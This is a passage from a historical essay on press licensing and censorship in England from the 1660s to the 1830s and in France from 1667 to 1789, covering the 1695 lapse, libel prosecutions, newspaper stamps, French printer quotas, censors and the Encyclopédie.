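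Atkyns made a similar complaint in 1664. He told Parliament that the stationers were "both Parties and Judges" and had brought in few or none of the many illegal books on the market. He was hardly neutral, since he held the royal patent for law books, had spent over £1,000 defending it in court, and wanted Parliament to accept that printing belonged to the king. To support that claim, he said that Henry VI's agents had smuggled a printer from Haarlem to Oxford before 1468, a story that rests on a book with a misprinted date.

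Both men stood to gain if the Company lost its powers, but they had grounds for their criticism, since the Company had probably long pursued piracy harder than sedition. Under L'Estrange, the surveyor and the royal messengers took over the main responsibility for finding unlicensed books.

### What the act stopped

In October 1663 L'Estrange raided John Twyn's shop before dawn and found him printing a tract that justified rebellion against the king. Twyn had tried to break up the type, and he refused to name the author. In February 1664 a court convicted him of treason and sentenced him to be hanged and quartered. The charge did not depend on the licensing act, but L'Estrange's new office had given him a reason to search the shop.

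Ordinary compliance was much poorer. Since the act required registration, most of the unregistered titles that Nipps found on the market after 1662 were illegal. The number of printing houses is less clear evidence. A survey of 1668 found 26, still above the limit, but the act let existing masters continue until they died. The plague of 1665 and the Great Fire of 1666 may have caused much of the fall from sixty, if L'Estrange's figure was right.

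Some illegal printing continued because officials left it alone. *Catholic print networks in Restoration England, 1660-1688* (Reutcke, 2020) describes a small but thriving London trade in Catholic books, centred on Somerset House, a royal palace where Catholic queens kept a chapel. Protestants and Catholics worked together in the trade, and some of the books became bestsellers. It was often unclear what made a book "popish". *‘Very Knaves Besides’* (Reutcke, 2020) argues that the Company, L'Estrange and the bishop of London, who enforced the act, each used it for their own purposes and at times informally tolerated Catholic printers. Reutcke suggests that Parliament kept renewing the act because it was so flexible.

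This usefully corrects the idea that every illegal book was a failure. But it could also excuse almost any amount of illegal printing, so supporting it requires cases in which officials knew about a press and let it run. Such cases are hard to find because the books are misleading about where they were printed. For example, the standard catalogue gives Antwerp as the place of printing for a Catholic work of 1676 that English state papers describe as printed in London.

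The government's clearest success was in controlling news. In July 1660 the Privy Council banned all printed news except two papers run by the journalist Henry Muddiman. L'Estrange took over the monopoly in 1663 but lost it to the official *London Gazette*, which began in November 1665 and had almost no printed competitor until 1679. Readers who wanted more could pay Muddiman for handwritten newsletters, which needed no licence because the act applied only to printing.

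### The lapse of 1679 to 1685

The act lapsed partly because of how Parliament had renewed it. The renewal of 1665 was to last until the end of the first session of the next Parliament. Charles then kept the same Parliament until 1679, so for more than thirteen years nobody had to vote on licensing. The next Parliament spent its only session quarrelling over whether to exclude his Catholic brother James from the throne, and it broke up in May 1679 without renewing the act. L'Estrange's post as surveyor lapsed with the act.

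New newspapers appeared within weeks. Charles issued a proclamation against unlicensed newsbooks in May 1680, and his judges and officials prosecuted opposition writers and printers. By the end of 1682 they had closed most of the opposition papers without a licensing act. The *Gazette*'s long monopoly may therefore have depended less on the act than on a government determined to control news and courts friendly to it.

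Parliament revived the act in 1685, after James became king. On 11 July L'Estrange was already taking testimony from a bookseller, James Dean, about a printed ballad, according to a catalogue entry for the Stationers' Company's *Documents relating to Roger L'Estrange*. The ballad celebrated the capture, three days earlier, of the Duke of Monmouth, who had led a rebellion against James. L'Estrange was evidently interested in more than the king's enemies. Parliament renewed the act once more, in 1693, and it expired for good in 1695.

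### Measuring 175 years of censorship

Two economists, Peter Murrell and Peter Grajzl, have tried to measure how these changes affected English writing. According to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Data on the effects of censorship in early modern England* (2025), they used a large language model to help produce a yearly index of censorship, combining the historical knowledge in the model with facts from published histories. Future Campus' *History by the numbers* reports that they also used an archive of about 60,000 texts and published all their prompts.

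They then used machine learning to score each text for innovativeness, which they treat as a measure of quality, and to measure the volume of writing. An existing statistical model divided the texts among eight themes, of which censorship affected three. The result is a table with one row for each theme in each year from 1525 to 1700, or 1,408 rows. To see how the effects developed, they used local projections, which means running a separate regression for each number of years after a change in censorship. In outline, a regression of this kind has the form

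*outcome h years later = theme effect + year effect + βₕ × (censorship now × affected theme) + other terms.*

Here the affected-theme term is 1 for a censored theme and 0 for the others, so βₕ measures how much the censored themes differ from the rest after h years. As in the study of Venetian publishers, changes that were the same for all the groups do not affect βₕ.

Murrell and Grajzl find that censorship reduced the amount of writing for a time, but output recovered within a decade. Innovativeness rose in the censored themes relative to the others. The findings held when they built the index with three other language models. They also held with an instrumental variable, a technique meant to account for governments often tightening censorship because of what people are already writing.

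Innovativeness may have increased because censorship silenced unoriginal writers more often than original ones, rather than because it made writers more original. Suppose that 100 authors write about religion in a normal year and 20 of them have new ideas. If censorship silences 5 of those 20 and 30 of the other 80, the innovative share rises from 20 to 23 per cent even though the number of innovative authors falls from 20 to 15. This is quite plausible, since a hack writer has less reason to risk prison than a believer does. Authors may also have found new ways to disguise their meaning, which software could score as innovation.

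The index is harder to check. It gives one value a year, so the 1,408 rows contain only 176 yearly values for censorship, and very large changes, like that of 1641, were rare. A language model that favours Siebert's account will rate the late 1630s as far more repressive than one that favours Clegg's. Using another model guards against the quirks of the first, but all of them have probably learned from the same histories.

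Part of the recovery may also consist of books that authors sent to Amsterdam because no London printer would take them. The standard digital collection of early English books includes English works printed abroad, and the study's archive may too. Such books would be evidence that authors were evading censorship, not that censorship frightened people less.

Still, England contrasts strikingly with Italy, where Blasutto and de la Croix estimate a large loss that lasted for generations. One likely reason is that English controls seldom lasted long, so an author who put a manuscript away had a fair chance of living to see it printed. The decree of 1637 lasted four years, the ordinance of 1643 had to be reinforced repeatedly, and the act of 1662 lapsed after seventeen years.

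## The end of English licensing in 1695 and punishment after publication

In 1693 Parliament renewed the licensing act for only two years. Early in 1695 a committee of the House of Commons recommended renewing it along with other expiring laws, but the Commons refused on 11 February. According to Deazley, the House of Lords then put the act back into the bill that continued the other laws, and the Commons sent Edward Clarke, the member for Taunton, to explain their refusal. The Lords gave way on 18 April. The act expired on 3 May, and although most of the clergy wanted licensing back, Parliament never restored it.

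### The Commons' reasons

Clarke brought the Lords eighteen reasons against the act. In the first, the House of Commons objected that it had "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made". According to its title, the act was meant to prevent seditious printing, yet it set no penalty for sedition. Courts punished sedition under the common law, which is built up from judges' decisions, and did not need the act to do so. The act's heavy penalties applied to matters that concerned neither Church nor state.

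Printers had often ignored the licensing requirement. *Liberating the Press* (Kazan, 2023) reports that the bibliographer D. F. McKenzie examined 458 of the 491 items then known from 1668 and found a licence of any kind on only 52, about one in nine. Kazan thinks officials never meant to license everything, and used a missing licence as a convenient charge against books they disliked for other reasons.

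Most of the remaining objections concerned trade. The Stationers' Company held the exclusive right to print most of the Latin and Greek classics, and the act kept out foreign editions of them, so scholars had to pay the Company's prices for inaccurate texts. Inspectors at the London customs house had no deadline for examining imported books, and damp books could rot while awaiting inspection. The Commons also objected that John Streater alone was free to print what he pleased.

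Some of the rules penalised people for handling things they could not identify. A customs officer could lose his post for opening a packet of books without the inspectors, but he could not know that it held books until he had opened it. A bookbinder could break the law by stitching a pirated edition that looked like the lawful one. A smith who made ironwork for a press without telling the Company owed £5, even if the customer had never said what the iron was for. Artifact-level control therefore exposed both honest tradesmen and secret printers to punishment.

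Two of the reasons concerned liberty more than trade. The act banned "offensive" books without defining the word, and the Commons pointed out that under the Catholic James II officials would have applied it to books against Catholicism. The Commons also complained that a royal messenger with a warrant could search anybody's house, by day or night, if he suspected it held unlicensed books.

### Locke's memorandum

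Several of these points came from the philosopher John Locke. Clarke had married Locke's cousin, and the two men and the lawyer John Freke called themselves the College and promoted measures in Parliament, mainly through Clarke. Locke had lived in Holland from 1683 to 1688 and knew how cheaply the Dutch sold books. In December 1694, or perhaps January 1695, he wrote a critique of the act for his friends to use.

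Locke thought a man should be free to print whatever he would speak, and be "answerable" for the one just as for the other (quoted in Robertson, 2020, *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered*). He argued that if fear of sedition justified gagging a man, fear of violence would justify imprisoning everyone officials suspected might commit treason. He rejected prior restraint, which means stopping a publication before it appears, but accepted punishment afterwards. He also thought words like "heretical" gave officials too much freedom. They might one day apply the word to the claim that the Earth moves, as they had once applied it to the belief that people lived on the far side of the globe.

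The comparison with speech was already familiar. A petition of 1693 had pointed out that nobody licensed talk, preaching or handwriting, and the pamphleteer Charles Blount had made the same argument in 1679. An anonymous writer identified a weakness in it in 1699, arguing that penal laws take effect at a distance, perhaps after the infection has spread, whereas a licenser stops it at the source. A seditious speech reaches only the people in earshot, but a printer could sell a thousand pamphlets before an official had read one. Locke could reply that licensers had not stopped such pamphlets either, and McKenzie's figures suggest he would have been right.

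According to Kazan, more than half of the memorandum is about the cost and quality of books. Locke called the Stationers a "lazy, ignorant Company" and thought it absurd for anyone to claim ownership of works by authors who had lived before printing. For newer books, he suggested limiting ownership to 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing.

### Did the Commons mean to free the press?

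The Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay thought the Commons "knew not what they were doing". He found complaints about fees, searches and customs in their reasons for ending licensing, but nothing about whether unlicensed printing was a good thing. Many later historians, including J. A. Downie, have agreed. Deazley also concludes that the arguments of Locke and the Commons had little to do with freedom of speech, and quotes J. P. Kenyon's judgement that the Company's control of the trade, "rather than any abstract love of freedom", persuaded the Commons.

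Robertson and the historian Geoff Kemp disagree. According to Robertson, members had heard plenty of principled argument by 1695. In January 1693 Blount published an adaptation of Milton's *Areopagitica* with an attack on the licenser Edmund Bohun, who lost his post within two weeks. A year later a member of Parliament told Bohun that "one side of our house is against any restraint of the press". In March 1695 Freke and Clarke wrote to Locke that the act's supporters preferred to talk about property because that was a popular word, while "Licenser is not". Kemp adds that most people at the time took liberty of the press to mean simply the end of licensing. If so, a member who attacked the licensers was defending that liberty, whatever else he complained about.

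A bill that Clarke introduced on 2 March 1695 is probably better evidence than any of the pamphlets. It would have replaced the act with rules that required no licence, and its sponsors told Locke that it allowed "absolute Liberty" to print everything that was lawful to speak. Clarke, who carried the eighteen practical reasons to the Lords, was therefore also sponsoring a bill based on Locke's principle. He had good cause to leave that principle out of the reasons, because bishops sat in the Lords and were unlikely to welcome it.

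But Clarke was also willing to bargain. In November 1695 he and Robert Harley, a rising politician, obtained leave to bring in another bill. It would have let a printer work without first getting a licence if he gave the licenser each sheet as he printed it. Officials would still have read a great deal of new work before it went on sale.

Other opponents of the act had mixed motives too. Eleven peers protested in 1693 that it left learning at the mercy of a "mercenary, and perhaps ignorant Licenser". Kazan suspects they objected more to messengers searching their houses.

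According to Kazan, the arguments were decades old, but circumstances had made members readier to accept them. In 1689 a court had refused to enforce the Royal African Company's trading monopoly, which made the Stationers' privileges look out of date. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, depended on investors who needed reliable news. From December 1694 the Triennial Act required a general election at least every three years, so members of either party might soon find their opponents choosing the licensers. This last explanation seems the most persuasive, since frequent elections gave even members who did not care about liberty a reason to let the licensing act lapse.

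Kazan also suggests that the Crown felt less need for the act after 1693, when a court convicted the printer William Anderton of treason for two pamphlets supporting the exiled James II. Anderton was executed. The judges had shown they could deal with the most dangerous printing by punishing the printer.

### Printing before and after the lapse

Robertson measures the change with the English Short Title Catalogue, the standard list of surviving items. The catalogue lists 1,434 titles for 1670 and 1,457 for 1687, both years when the act was in force. The average for 1691–94 was already higher, at 1,749, because the revolution of 1688 that replaced James with William and Mary had started many quarrels. After the act lapsed, output reached 3,001 titles in 1715. It fell to 2,112 in 1718, still about a fifth above the average for the last years of licensing.

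Politics caused much of the 1715 peak, since a new king had just arrived from Hanover and supporters of the Stuarts were in revolt. In 1716 Parliament lengthened the gap between elections to seven years, and Robertson thinks this helped to reduce output. The 1718 figure is therefore a fairer guide to the effect of the lapse.

Robertson's totals for longer periods show less growth in England than one might expect.

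| Place of printing | Titles, 1651–1700 | Titles, 1701–50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 71,385 | 88,450 | +24% |
| Scotland | 3,373 | 11,574 | +243% |
| Ireland | 1,743 | 9,205 | +428% |

The first period includes several years without licensing, such as 1679 to 1685, so the table understates the effect of the lapse in England. The growth elsewhere also had other causes. Scotland had its own censors, and in Ireland the king's printer had been losing his monopoly since 1681. Robertson also estimates that books per person in the British Isles rose from 4.3 in the first half-century to 6.9 in the second, assuming an average edition of 500 copies before 1700 and 600 afterwards. With 500 copies throughout, the second figure would be 5.7.

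Newspapers changed much more than books. The *London Gazette* was the only one at the start of 1695, but by the end of the year readers could also buy the *Post Boy*, the *Flying Post* and the *Post Man*. By 1704 newspapers were selling 44,000 copies a week. The catalogue doesn't show most of this growth because it counts each newspaper as one title, however many issues it had. In 1710, for example, 19 periodicals produced just over 2,300 issues.

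The lapse also ended the limits on the number of presses and on where printing was allowed. Kazan puts the number of presses in London at 50 in 1695 and 150 in 1705. The act had confined printing to London, York and the two universities, but a printer who had apparently expected the lapse was at work in Bristol by May 1695. Others followed in Shrewsbury in 1696 and Exeter in 1698, and by the mid-1720s the provinces had about two dozen newspapers. The limits on presses had evidently held back a good deal of lawful business, though they had not stopped secret printing.

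### Failed bills and the copyright act of 1710

Few people in 1695 expected the lapse to be permanent. Kazan counts nine bills on the press between then and 1710. None passed the Commons, and only one would have revived the act of 1662. Thomas Tenison, the archbishop of Canterbury, proposed several milder measures that did not involve licensing, and complained in 1704 that they had failed "because they were bills of restraint". The Stationers wanted their old influence back, the Church wanted more protection and the Crown wanted to go on granting patents for books, so it was hard to draft a bill that satisfied all three.

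Opponents also had better arguments by now. Matthew Tindal's pamphlets helped defeat a bill in 1699, and a member present explained that the House did not want any one person to judge what was fit to publish. George Ridpath, who owned the *Flying Post*, told Harley in 1696 that waiting for a licence ruined the market for news and drove booksellers to more profitable illegal work. Even some Tories, the party closest to the Church, came to see that a licenser would serve whichever party was in power. Downie gives more weight to the government's success at managing opinion through friendly newspapers. That may well be why ministers did not press harder, since Harley paid writers and preferred influencing the press to silencing it.

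Some reformers proposed identifying people instead of approving texts. In 1704 and 1709 the novelist and journalist Daniel Defoe called for a compulsory imprint. Lewis Maidwell, a schoolmaster, suggested in 1700 that an official record the title of every work and the name of its printer or bookseller without reading the work. In 1711 William Mascall wanted printers to swear how many copies they had made, and wanted the law to treat any work that used initials or dashes in place of words as a libel. Parliament adopted none of these schemes.

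The booksellers most wanted statutory protection for their titles, which the Company's members had lost when licensing lapsed. They regained it through the copyright act of 1710, which Deazley traces to their lobbying. The act gave the author of a new book, or whoever bought the rights, fourteen years of exclusive printing, and another fourteen if the author was still alive at the end of that term. Books already in print got 21 years. To claim the act's penalties against pirates, an owner had to enter the title at Stationers' Hall, but nobody had to approve the text.

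Earlier measures had protected the trade's property in return for its help against sedition. After the 1710 act, a bookseller could protect a title without supporting censorship, so the bishops lost their most useful ally. The act came too late to explain why the earlier bills had failed, but it made another alliance less likely. Booksellers went on claiming a permanent right to their titles until 1774, when the House of Lords limited them to the terms in the act.

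### Who answered for a libel

After 1695 the government relied more on seditious libel, the crime of publishing material that brought it into contempt. This was actor-level control. Prosecutors could charge the author, the printer, the publisher and anyone who sold copies, and truth was no defence. At the trial of the journalist John Tutchin in 1704, Chief Justice Holt told the jury that no government could survive if people were free to give others a bad opinion of it.

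When prosecutors could not find the anonymous author of a work, they could usually prosecute its printer, publisher or seller instead. In 1714 the pamphleteer John Oldmixon thought licensing unnecessary because printers and publishers were as accountable as authors, so the state would always know whom to punish. Booksellers risked prosecution even for pamphlets they had not read. In 1770 a court convicted the bookseller John Almon because his shop had sold a magazine containing an attack on the king, although he said his staff had sold it without his knowledge.

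Judges told juries to decide only whether the defendant had published the words and whether the words referred to the people the prosecutor named. The judge then decided whether the words were seditious. Some juries resisted. When Henry Woodfall stood trial in 1770 for first printing the same attack, the jury found him guilty of "printing and publishing only", and the court could not treat the verdict as a conviction. The Libel Act of 1792 let jurors decide the whole question of guilt. In December of that year, a jury still convicted Thomas Paine, who had fled to France, over the second part of his *Rights of Man*.

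### General warrants, Wilkes and Entick

To find people to prosecute, officials before 1695 often used general warrants, which did not name the people to be arrested or the places to be searched. A 1662 warrant let Roger L'Estrange search any house, shop or warehouse for seditious or unlicensed papers. Within weeks of the end of licensing, law officers advised the government that it could no longer issue a general warrant to search for presses and now needed specific information, given on oath.

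Secretaries of state kept signing general warrants, but Robertson finds that the warrants became narrower. Most of the old examples that government lawyers collected in 1763 at least gave the title of the offending work.

They needed these precedents because of John Wilkes, a member of Parliament. In April 1763 issue 45 of his weekly, the *North Briton*, attacked a speech that ministers had written for the king. Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, signed a warrant for its authors, printers and publishers without naming any of them, and his messengers arrested nearly fifty people. Wilkes sued over the search of his house and won £1,000. A journeyman printer who earned a guinea a week won £300, more than five years' wages, for about six hours in custody, even though the messenger had given him beefsteak and beer.

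The warrant in John Entick's case did name its target. In November 1762 messengers spent four hours going through the papers of Entick, who wrote for another opposition weekly, *The Monitor*. In 1765 Chief Justice Camden ruled that no law allowed a secretary of state to order the seizure of a person's private papers. He traced the practice to the act of 1662, which had expired seventy years earlier.

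These rulings protected people from searches but did not change the law of libel. Wilkes reprinted issue 45, then left for France in December 1763. A court convicted him in his absence in February 1764 for the reprint, and he went to prison when he returned in 1768.

### Did prosecution frighten printers more than licensing had?

Thomas Keymer, a literary historian, argues that people in the book trade did not feel any freer after 1695 than before. Robertson thinks this is slightly overstated. The new regime could certainly be savage. Officials jailed the anti-corruption campaigner Robert Crosfeild in 1696 and several times afterwards. Around 1720 John Matthews, a nineteen-year-old printer's apprentice, was hanged for a pamphlet supporting the Stuarts. But his crime was treason, and John Twyn and Anderton had been executed for treason while licensing was in force, so the death penalty was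 a risk under both systems.

After licensing lapsed, less dangerous books became harder to prosecute. Prosecutors had previously needed to show only that a book had no licence, and about eight items in nine had none in 1668. Now they had to convince a court that the book's words were criminal. Printing sermons or almanacs without a licence no longer gave officials an excuse to raid the shop.

People's choices about what to print also suggest that they were less afraid. Locke first mentioned his unorthodox book *The Reasonableness of Christianity* in a letter one week after the act expired, and published it later that year. A grand jury complained about it in 1697, but nobody punished him. Two new editions of Milton's prose, in 1697 and 1698, included *Areopagitica*. In the summer of 1695 a secretary of state was already complaining that London "swarmes with seditious Pamphletts".

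Political journalists gained less than theologians. In 1731 the government convicted Richard Francklin, who published *The Craftsman*, the leading opposition paper, and Robertson thinks this may have deterred others. Authors and printers now had to guess what a judge would think. A licenser would have told them in advance, although Prynne's case shows that a licenser's approval did not always protect them. Prosecution seems to have restrained the trade less than licensing had, though it perhaps restrained opposition newspapers almost as much. It certainly burdened lawful printers less, because they could open a shop in Exeter or buy a third press without asking anyone.

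### The newspaper stamp and the unstamped papers

In 1712 another press bill failed in the Commons, but Parliament passed a tax that partly served the same purpose. Each copy of a newspaper had to carry a stamp, which cost a halfpenny for a half-sheet and a penny for a whole sheet, at a time when many papers sold for only a penny. This was a simple artifact-level control, since an officer could check a copy for its stamp without reading it. Several papers closed. Others avoided the stamp by expanding to a sheet and a half, which made them pamphlets, taxed at a few shillings for the whole edition. Parliament did not close this loophole until 1725.

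Later governments raised the duty in steps, largely to pay for wars, and by 1815 it was fourpence. A typical newspaper then cost sevenpence, too much for most working people. In 1819, after cavalry killed protesters at a reform meeting in Manchester, Parliament extended the stamp to cheap political weeklies that had escaped it by printing comment instead of news. Publishers of such papers also had to give a bond against future fines for libel. In London the bond was £300, the same sum as in 1637.

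In July 1831 Henry Hetherington, a London printer, openly broke the law by starting the *Poor Man's Guardian*, an unstamped weekly for working-class readers that sold for a penny. Its sales reached perhaps 15,000 copies a week, which would have brought in £62 10s. The stamp duty on that many copies was £250, which he could not have paid at any price his readers could afford.

Although Hetherington put his name on the paper, and an act of 1799 had made printers register their presses, the authorities went mainly after the street sellers. Magistrates could jail a seller for up to three months without a jury, and more than 700 went to prison between 1830 and 1836. The jailings made little difference to the supply. Hetherington advertised for unemployed men with nothing to lose, and supporters collected money for those in jail. For a man without work, the expected profit could outweigh a few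 weeks in prison. Hetherington himself served two terms of six months. In June 1834, after magistrates had spent three years jailing people for selling the *Guardian*, a jury decided that it was not legally a newspaper.

By 1836 larger illegal weeklies had overtaken the *Guardian*, and London's unstamped papers together sold an estimated 200,000 copies a week. Publishers who paid the duty complained that these papers were undercutting them. That September the government cut the duty to a penny, and the same act increased the penalties and gave officers stronger powers of search and seizure. The illegal papers disappeared within months. Hetherington began to pay for stamps and raised his price.

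After the cut, a publisher who evaded the duty saved only a quarter as much as before. Heavier penalties made evasion riskier at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each change reduced it, but years of jailing sellers had failed to stop evasion at the old rate. Stamped newspapers also became much cheaper. Publishers bought about 39 million stamps in 1836 and 122 million in 1854, the year before Parliament abolished the compulsory duty.

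## Printer quotas, censors and smuggling in France, 1667 to 1789

After 1695 anyone in England could set up a press without permission, but in France the crown still decided how many printers each town could have, who they were and what they could print. Francis I's 1535 ban on all printing had failed within weeks, but Louis XIV's ministers built a system that lasted until the Revolution. In its last decades it covered about three hundred licensed printers, according to McLeod's *Social Status and the Politics of Printers in Eighteenth-Century Bordeaux*.

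According to the University of Utah, Jean-Baptiste Colbert, one of the king's chief ministers, banned all new printers in 1667. He also cut the number of existing shops and revived censorship, which had slackened in the 1650s, according to Primary Sources on Copyright. The government remembered the Fronde, the revolts of 1648 to 1653, when Paris presses had printed huge numbers of pamphlets. Juratic explains in *Paris et le livre au siècle des Lumières* that officials particularly distrusted the smallest shops, which they suspected of taking illegal work to survive.

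### Thirty-six printers in Paris

In August 1686 a royal edict set the number of printing shops in Paris at 36. The guild was to admit no new master printers until the number had fallen to 36, which took a long time. Vacancies would then go first to the sons and sons-in-law of masters. Juratic's figures show how the trade changed between the start of the eighteenth century and the Revolution. The third row is the product of the first two.

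| Paris | About 1701 | Late 1780s |
|---|---|---|
| Printing shops | 50 | 36 |
| Average presses per shop | 4 | Nearly 10 |
| Presses in all | About 200 | About 350 |
| Workers | About a third of the later number | More than 1,000 |

The number of shops fell by more than a quarter while the number of presses rose by about three quarters. The quota controlled who could run a printing shop, so masters could still add presses, and the government did not object. Its trade rules of 1723 required every shop to have at least four presses and nine sets of type, whereas the English rules of 1637 and 1662 had limited most masters to two presses. French officials wanted a few large, solvent shops whose owners had a lot to lose.

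The Paris guild of printers and booksellers did most of the checking. *Reading, Writing, and Publishing in Eighteenth-Century France* (Darnton, 1971) describes officers who visited each shop every three months and met on Tuesdays and Fridays to inspect books arriving in the city. The shop visits can't have caught much. A sixteen-page pamphlet occupied a shop for about four and a half of the roughly 78 working days in three months, so a visit had about a one in seventeen chance of interrupting the job.

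As in London, the threat of losing the licence was a better deterrent. Darnton thinks most master printers preferred the safe income from prayer books to the risk of printing Voltaire. McLeod finds in *Licensing Loyalty* that established printers came to support the quotas and lobbied for them.

### Quotas in the provinces

The crown extended quotas to the provinces in 1704, revised them in 1739 and later cut some of them. *B. The legislative and regulatory framework* (2020), a study of the book trade in Lower Normandy, gives the numbers town by town. In 1704 the region could have nine printers: four in Caen, two in Alençon and one each in Bayeux, Coutances and Lisieux. The decree of 31 March 1739 added one for Avranches, making ten, and closed the trade in Saint-Lô, Sées, Valognes and Vire.

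The quota of 1704 allowed no printers in those four towns, yet some presses there had evidently kept running for 35 years. The decree of 1739 also had little effect at Saint-Lô, where Julien Hermant went on printing for the local college, probably with the quiet agreement of officials who found him useful when troops passed through. In 1759 the government repeated the order and threatened confiscation and a fine of 500 livres. Hermant then stopped printing and kept only his bookshop. Nine years later a local official asked for Saint-Lô to have a printer again, saying that one would be "useful in wartime".

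Anyone who wanted a vacant printer's place needed many documents. When François-Bonaventure Mistral applied for one at Lisieux in 1767, he submitted his apprenticeship contract from Marseille, a journeyman's certificate, proof of baptism, a school certificate and a letter from the bishop about his conduct. If several candidates applied, they competed for the place, but the government in Paris made the final choice.

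Inspection was less strict than admission. Royal investigators reported from Caen in 1764 that the same few masters kept returning to guild office and were lenient with one another. The investigators recommended having the police inspect incoming books instead.

In Bordeaux, the quota limited the city to eight printers at a time and made those who remained rich. McLeod found that one printer who died in 1738 left property worth 4,425 livres, while most of those working late in the century were worth around 50,000 or more. In principle, this wealth gave them more to lose by disobeying. But they had also married into the city's better families, and McLeod argues that these connections gave them considerable immunity from royal censorship. The threat of losing a licence was strong only if officials were willing to carry it out, and a rich printer with relatives in local office was harder to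 punish than a poor one.

### What a censor did

From 1701 almost every book printed in France, including reprints of old works, needed permission from the chancellor or the keeper of the seals, the ministers in charge of justice. By 1777 the procedure was so complicated that publishers could buy a guide to it. Juratic counts at least six steps in the simplest cases. The author or publisher gave the manuscript to the secretary of the book trade office, who registered it and passed it to a censor. The censor reported to the director of the book trade, who forwarded the report to the minister for a decision. The secretary then told the applicant the result, and the guild received a copy. A full privilege also required a fee, a sealed document and another registration.

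Approval took longer for printers far from Paris. Pierre Chalopin of Caen obtained a privilege in March 1753 for a devotional book by a priest who had died in 1680. A censor at the Sorbonne approved it in February 1754, the Paris guild registered it in April and the Caen guild in May, and it appeared in 1755. The book was not urgent, and an earlier edition had come out in Caen in 1743, but a pamphlet on current affairs would have been out of date after such a wait. For items of up to two sheets, such as posters and songs, printers could instead get permission from the local police.

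The crown had more than a hundred censors by the 1770s, mostly scholars, clergymen and lawyers who read manuscripts alongside other work. Juratic gives an estimate of three or four thousand titles a year for France around 1770. Even if publishers had submitted every one, each censor would have had no more than about forty a year to read. As in Milton's London, there were probably enough people to do the reading.

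The censors' instructions were a bigger problem. Seaward (2013), in *The French Government and the Policing of the Extra-Territorial Print Trade, 1770-1789*, notes that censors had only a general duty to stop attacks on the crown, the Church and morality. One notoriously passed the Koran because he found nothing in it against Christianity. Others used their freedom more deliberately. In November 1788 the abbé Guyot recommended a privilege for a book calling for twice as many commoners in the Estates-General, the national assembly the king was about to summon. *Royal Book Censorship on the Eve of Revolution (May-December 1788)* points out that the Parlement of Paris was then insisting on the old, unrepresentative arrangement.

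### Permissions that nobody announced

A book with a privilege had the king's permission printed inside it, so approving a daring work embarrassed the minister as well as the censor. Before Louis XIV died in 1715, officials had begun avoiding this by granting tacit permissions. A censor read the manuscript and the guild recorded the decision, but the permission did not appear in the book, so no official had publicly approved it if the clergy or the judges complained.

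Chrétien-Guillaume de Lamoignon de Malesherbes, who directed the book trade from 1750 to 1763, made the tacit permission a normal way to publish. He used it for works that he could not openly approve but saw no good reason to suppress. In the later eighteenth century, by one estimate that Seaward cites, almost as many books appeared with informal permissions as with a royal privilege. Simple toleration ranked below the tacit permission, with officials giving nothing in writing and promising only to leave the printer alone.

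Books with tacit permission usually carried a false foreign address. A Paris publisher with official consent would put "The Hague" or "London" on the title page, which made the book look like contraband. This undermined one of the main uses of an imprint, because inspectors could no longer tell from the address whether a book was French, foreign, tolerated or illegal. It also gave respectable publishers practice in falsifying addresses, as smugglers did.

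An official's support for a book did not bind the other authorities. In 1762 the Paris bookseller Duchesne published Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Émile*, a treatise on education, under the name of a publisher in The Hague. The book had no permission of any kind, although Malesherbes had helped Rousseau find a publisher. The Parlement condemned it as soon as it came out, and Rousseau fled to avoid arrest.

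The police made similar compromises over bookselling. From 1712 Paris had 120 licensed pedlars, who wore a badge. Many others sold books from under their cloaks, and in the 1750s the head of the Paris police decided to watch them instead of chasing them. In 1768 his successor, Antoine de Sartine, issued rules for these unlicensed sellers, in effect accepting that they existed. Other dealers kept shops in privileged places, such as the duke of Orléans's Palais Royal, where the guild's officers had no power. One of these dealers, Étienne Vincent Robin, was among the largest Paris customers of Voltaire's publishers in Geneva.

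### How the Encyclopédie survived

The *Encyclopédie* tested this arrangement for two decades. Denis Diderot and the mathematician Jean d'Alembert edited it for a group of Paris publishers led by André-François Le Breton, and it began in 1751 with a royal privilege. Almost at once, critics accused the abbé de Prades of materialism over his Sorbonne theology thesis, and it came out that he was a contributor, as Leca-Tsiomis recounts in *The Fight for the Encyclopaedia's Publication*. The University of Chicago's chronology, *Research & Archival Materials*, reports that a bishop at court warned the king against the *Encyclopédie* and got Malesherbes to appoint three censors.

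In February 1752 the royal council banned the first two volumes of the Encyclopédie. Malesherbes, whose office was supposed to enforce the ban, sheltered the manuscripts in his own house. Publication resumed the next year and continued until 1759, when the council revoked the privilege. By then the publishers had printed seven volumes, subscribers had paid for more, and a complete ban would have ruined several of the most important businesses in the Paris guild. The government therefore allowed the publishers to issue the volumes of engraved plates, while they kept printing the text in secret.

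The last ten volumes of text came out together in 1765 with the address of Samuel Fauche, a bookseller in Neuchâtel, a Swiss principality under the king of Prussia. In 1762, during this secret work, Le Breton was head of the Paris guild, which was supposed to find illegal printing.

The final volume of plates for the *Encyclopédie* appeared in 1772. Darnton estimates in *The Encyclopedie Wars of Prerevolutionary France* that the publishers made a gross profit of about 2.5 million livres. The government still refused to let them sell the book openly, and most of the 4,225 sets went abroad. So the ban limited how many French readers had the first edition, though it did not stop anyone from writing or printing it. A second edition came from Geneva, whose publishers hoped to sell half of their 2,200 sets in France.

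### Printers across the border

Foreign printers had been supplying French readers since the Reformation. By the middle of the eighteenth century educated people across Europe read French, so printers in Amsterdam, Geneva or Liège could sell French books elsewhere even when France was closed to them. Avignon, which belonged to the pope, was another centre of this trade. The censors in these places were mostly more lenient than those in France. Marc-Michel Rey, a Genevan in Amsterdam, published Rousseau. Dutch printers also produced French-language newspapers carrying political news that the French papers could not print.

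The Dutch and Genevan governments cooperated with France when it pressed them hard enough. In 1772 French diplomats traced *Le Gazetier cuirassé* ("The armour-plated gazetteer"), a collection of scandalous stories about the court, from a Geneva bookseller to Rey's shop. The Dutch authorities searched the shop, found copies and decided to punish him. Ten years later Geneva jailed the publisher Jean Abram Nouffer for nearly a month over several illegal titles, but its council cleared him of printing the one that had angered the French government most. Seaward concludes that this pressure worked fairly well against particular books. France could not have kept it up against the whole foreign book trade.

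French policy also gave these printers much of their business. The crown repeatedly renewed the privileges of Paris publishers, so printers elsewhere in France had little new work they could legally do. In a 1777 survey, officials recorded Norman printers' complaints that Paris privileges left them few titles to print. Provincial booksellers therefore turned to foreign publishers, who reprinted successful Paris books without permission and swapped them for other stock, sheet for sheet.

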